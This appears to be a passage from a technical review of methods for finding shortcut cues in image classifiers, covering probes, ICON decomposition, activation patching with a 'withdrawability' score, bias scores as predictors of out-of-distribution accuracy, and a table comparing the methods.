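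In a separate test, a skin-disease classifier was much worse at detecting acne in older patients, and it also encoded age. But weakening the encoding did not consistently reduce the unfairness, so a shortcut was probably not the main cause. This method can study cues that ablation can't, but it takes a lot of computation. The chest X-ray analysis used 125 trained networks for each dataset.

Probes can also give false alarms because of the images used to test them. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) audited a skin-cancer classifier for a microscope-lens artefact that had never appeared in its training images. They kept the classifier fixed and changed only how often the artefact appeared with melanoma in the audit images. As that correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the artefact's share of the total probe score across all concepts rose to as much as 12%.

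The researchers' own method, ICON, considers all the concepts together and divides the variation in a layer's activity among them. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the unseen artefact. When the researchers trained classifiers to use the artefact, its share at the output rose to as much as 43%. ICON needs labels for every concept and still measures associations, so it would be sensible to confirm its results by removing the artefact from the images.

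Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, probes decoded the count poorly from the objects' states, but changing those states strongly affected the answer. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from states that no longer affected the answer.

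In Gerigk and colleagues' robot experiments, a new training method reduced how often the model π0 followed the camera angle from 99% to 0%, but probes could still identify the task from the model's visual states. A tester who relied on probes would have concluded that the shortcut was still there.

### Swapping states inside the network

Huang and Chang use *activation patching*, which copies internal states from one run of a network into another. Wang and Lu use the same technique to follow a cue through the network. They run the network on the original image and on a copy without the cue. At one layer, they replace the original run's states at the cue's location with those from the cue-free run, then run the remaining layers. They repeat this for each layer, starting from the two unpatched runs each time.

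Their *withdrawability* score for layer l is

W_l = [z_c(x) − z_c(x, swapped at l)] / [z_c(x) − z_c(x without q)]

The denominator is Δ, the effect of removing the cue from the image. Suppose a picture of a duck on a lake has a "waterbird" logit of 6, which falls to 4 when the lake is removed. If swapping the lake's states at an early layer gives a logit of 4.2, W is 1.8 / 2 = 0.9, so the swap reproduces most of the effect of removing the lake. If the same swap at a late layer gives 5.8, W is 0.1.

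Withdrawability falls because, by the late layers, the network has mixed information about the lake into its states for other parts of the picture, including the duck. Replacing only the states at the lake's location therefore leaves most of the lake's influence intact. Wang and Lu call this *lock-in* and define its onset as the first of three consecutive layers at which W is 0.2 or less. They found it in 86% to 93% of the cases they tested, with a median onset between 57% and 66% of the way through the network.

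The paper's subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", is easy to misread because the lake is present in the input whenever lock-in occurs. Its effect persists in later layers after the swap. A network that receives only the picture without the lake cannot use the lake. The effect can also be undone, since replacing every state at a late layer, including those outside the lake's location, would reproduce the cue-free answer exactly.

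The test guarantees some loss of withdrawability in transformers. A standard vision transformer computes its answer from a *class token*, an extra unit that collects information from the image patches, and Wang and Lu never replace this token. Changing the patches after the last layer cannot affect the answer, so W must be zero there. The median onset in their transformers came well before the last layer, at 57% and 62% of the depth, so the test's design does not explain the whole result.

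Knowing the lock-in depth can help with repairs, since the best corrections before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than the best corrections after it. Wang and Lu also report that correcting internal states removed more of a cue's influence than editing the image. On Waterbirds, the remaining influence was 0.14 after internal correction and 0.36 after editing, where 0 means the answer matches the one for the cue-free reference image. But an edit that reproduced the reference image would score 0 by definition, so the 0.36 reflects a difference between the edited and reference images. It is not evidence that a cue can survive its complete removal from the input.

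State swapping relies on ablation to select cases, since Wang and Lu keep only those where removing the cue lowers the logit by at least 0.5. It also needs a cue confined to part of the image. Colour and texture usually cover the whole image, and swapping every location in a CNN would give a W of 1 at every layer, so W would not show how the cue spread.

### Predicting failure on new data

To find out how often a model will fail in use, a tester needs new labelled images from the places where people will use it, such as X-rays from other hospitals. These images can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, but they cannot identify it, because images from another hospital may differ in equipment, patients and disease rates all at once.

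Collecting new data is expensive, so it would be useful if a model's score on a bias test predicted its performance on new data. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested this in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* with 48 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways. They measured shape bias on cue-conflict images and, as a form of cue ablation, relative accuracy on frequency-filtered photographs.

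The table shows Gavrikov and Keuper's rank correlations between these scores and accuracy on four groups of tests. A dash means the correlation was not statistically significant. The ordinary photographs include ImageNet-V2, a test set collected about ten years after the original.

| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted or difficult photographs | Sketches, paintings and stylised images | Adversarial changes |
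|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | −0.76 | −0.53 | – | 0.47 |
| Relative accuracy, high frequencies removed | – | – | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Relative accuracy, low frequencies removed | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.53 | −0.40 |

Networks with a stronger shape bias did worse on ordinary photographs, and no score predicted better performance on all four groups. The correlations also depended on which networks were in the sample. Without the adversarially trained networks, shape bias no longer correlated with performance on corrupted photographs, but it did correlate with performance on sketches and paintings (0.41).

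The score with low frequencies removed did best overall, but even the highest-scoring network recognised only about 9% of those filtered images. Plain ImageNet accuracy was just as useful a guide, with an average correlation of 0.79 with the other tests, excluding the stylised and adversarial ones. All 48 networks had the same architecture, so the relationships could differ for other architectures.

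Kim and colleagues later found a link between cue sensitivity and accuracy on familiar kinds of images. This link does not show whether ablation scores predict accuracy on new data, so for now a good score is no substitute for testing on such data.

### Which method to use when

| Method | What it needs | What it shows | Advantage over ablation | Weakness compared with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
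| Cue ablation | A suspected cue and a clean way to remove it | How much the output depends on the cue | – | – |
| Crossed-cue test | Images with every pairing of cue and label | Errors when the cue is misleading | Shows the harm directly, and works for cues that cannot be removed | Low scores can have other causes |
| Heat map | Usually the model's internals | Where influential pixels may be | Can suggest an unsuspected cue | Cannot separate colour, texture and shape, and gives false alarms |
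| Probe | Internal states and labels for the cue | Whether the model encodes the cue | Can study cues that are not visible to people | Does not show use |
| Changing the encoding | Many trained models and labels for the cue | Whether errors change with the encoding | Can study cues such as age | Expensive, and studies retrained models |
| State swapping | Internals, the cue's location and a cue-free copy | Where in the network the cue's effect can be reversed | Helps decide where to make a repair | Does not suit cues that cover the whole image |
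| New data | Labelled images from the intended setting | How often the model fails there | Realistic, and needs no suspected cue | Does not identify the cause |

When the tester already suspects a cue, the easiest first step is to count how often it appears with each label in the training data. Comparing an ablation of the cue with an irrelevant change of similar size then shows whether the model relies on it. If the scores fall, or if the model could be using another cue in place of the missing one, the next step is a crossed test that records which wrong answers the model gives. New data from the intended setting can show how much the problem matters in practice. Probes and state swapping are worth the effort mainly for explaining or repairing the model.

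When the tester doesn't suspect a particular shortcut, testing on new data is a better starting point than cue ablation, because a group of unexpected failures gives the tester something to investigate. Covering the evidence the model should use, such as the lungs or the lesion, can also show that some shortcut is available without the tester having to guess which. Heat maps of the failures and of the model's most confident successes may then suggest candidates. For patterns that are hard to recognise by eye, *Representation Is Not Reliance* uses automated concept discovery to find recurring visual patterns inside a model, then weakens them to see whether the model's predictions change. The toolkit *SHORTKIT-ML* combines several kinds of test for medical images, including probes and searches for groups of images on which a model does badly.

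Each candidate from such a search still needs an ablation or a crossed test. A search through many patterns will find some that correlate with the errors by chance, so the tester should run that test on images not used in the search.
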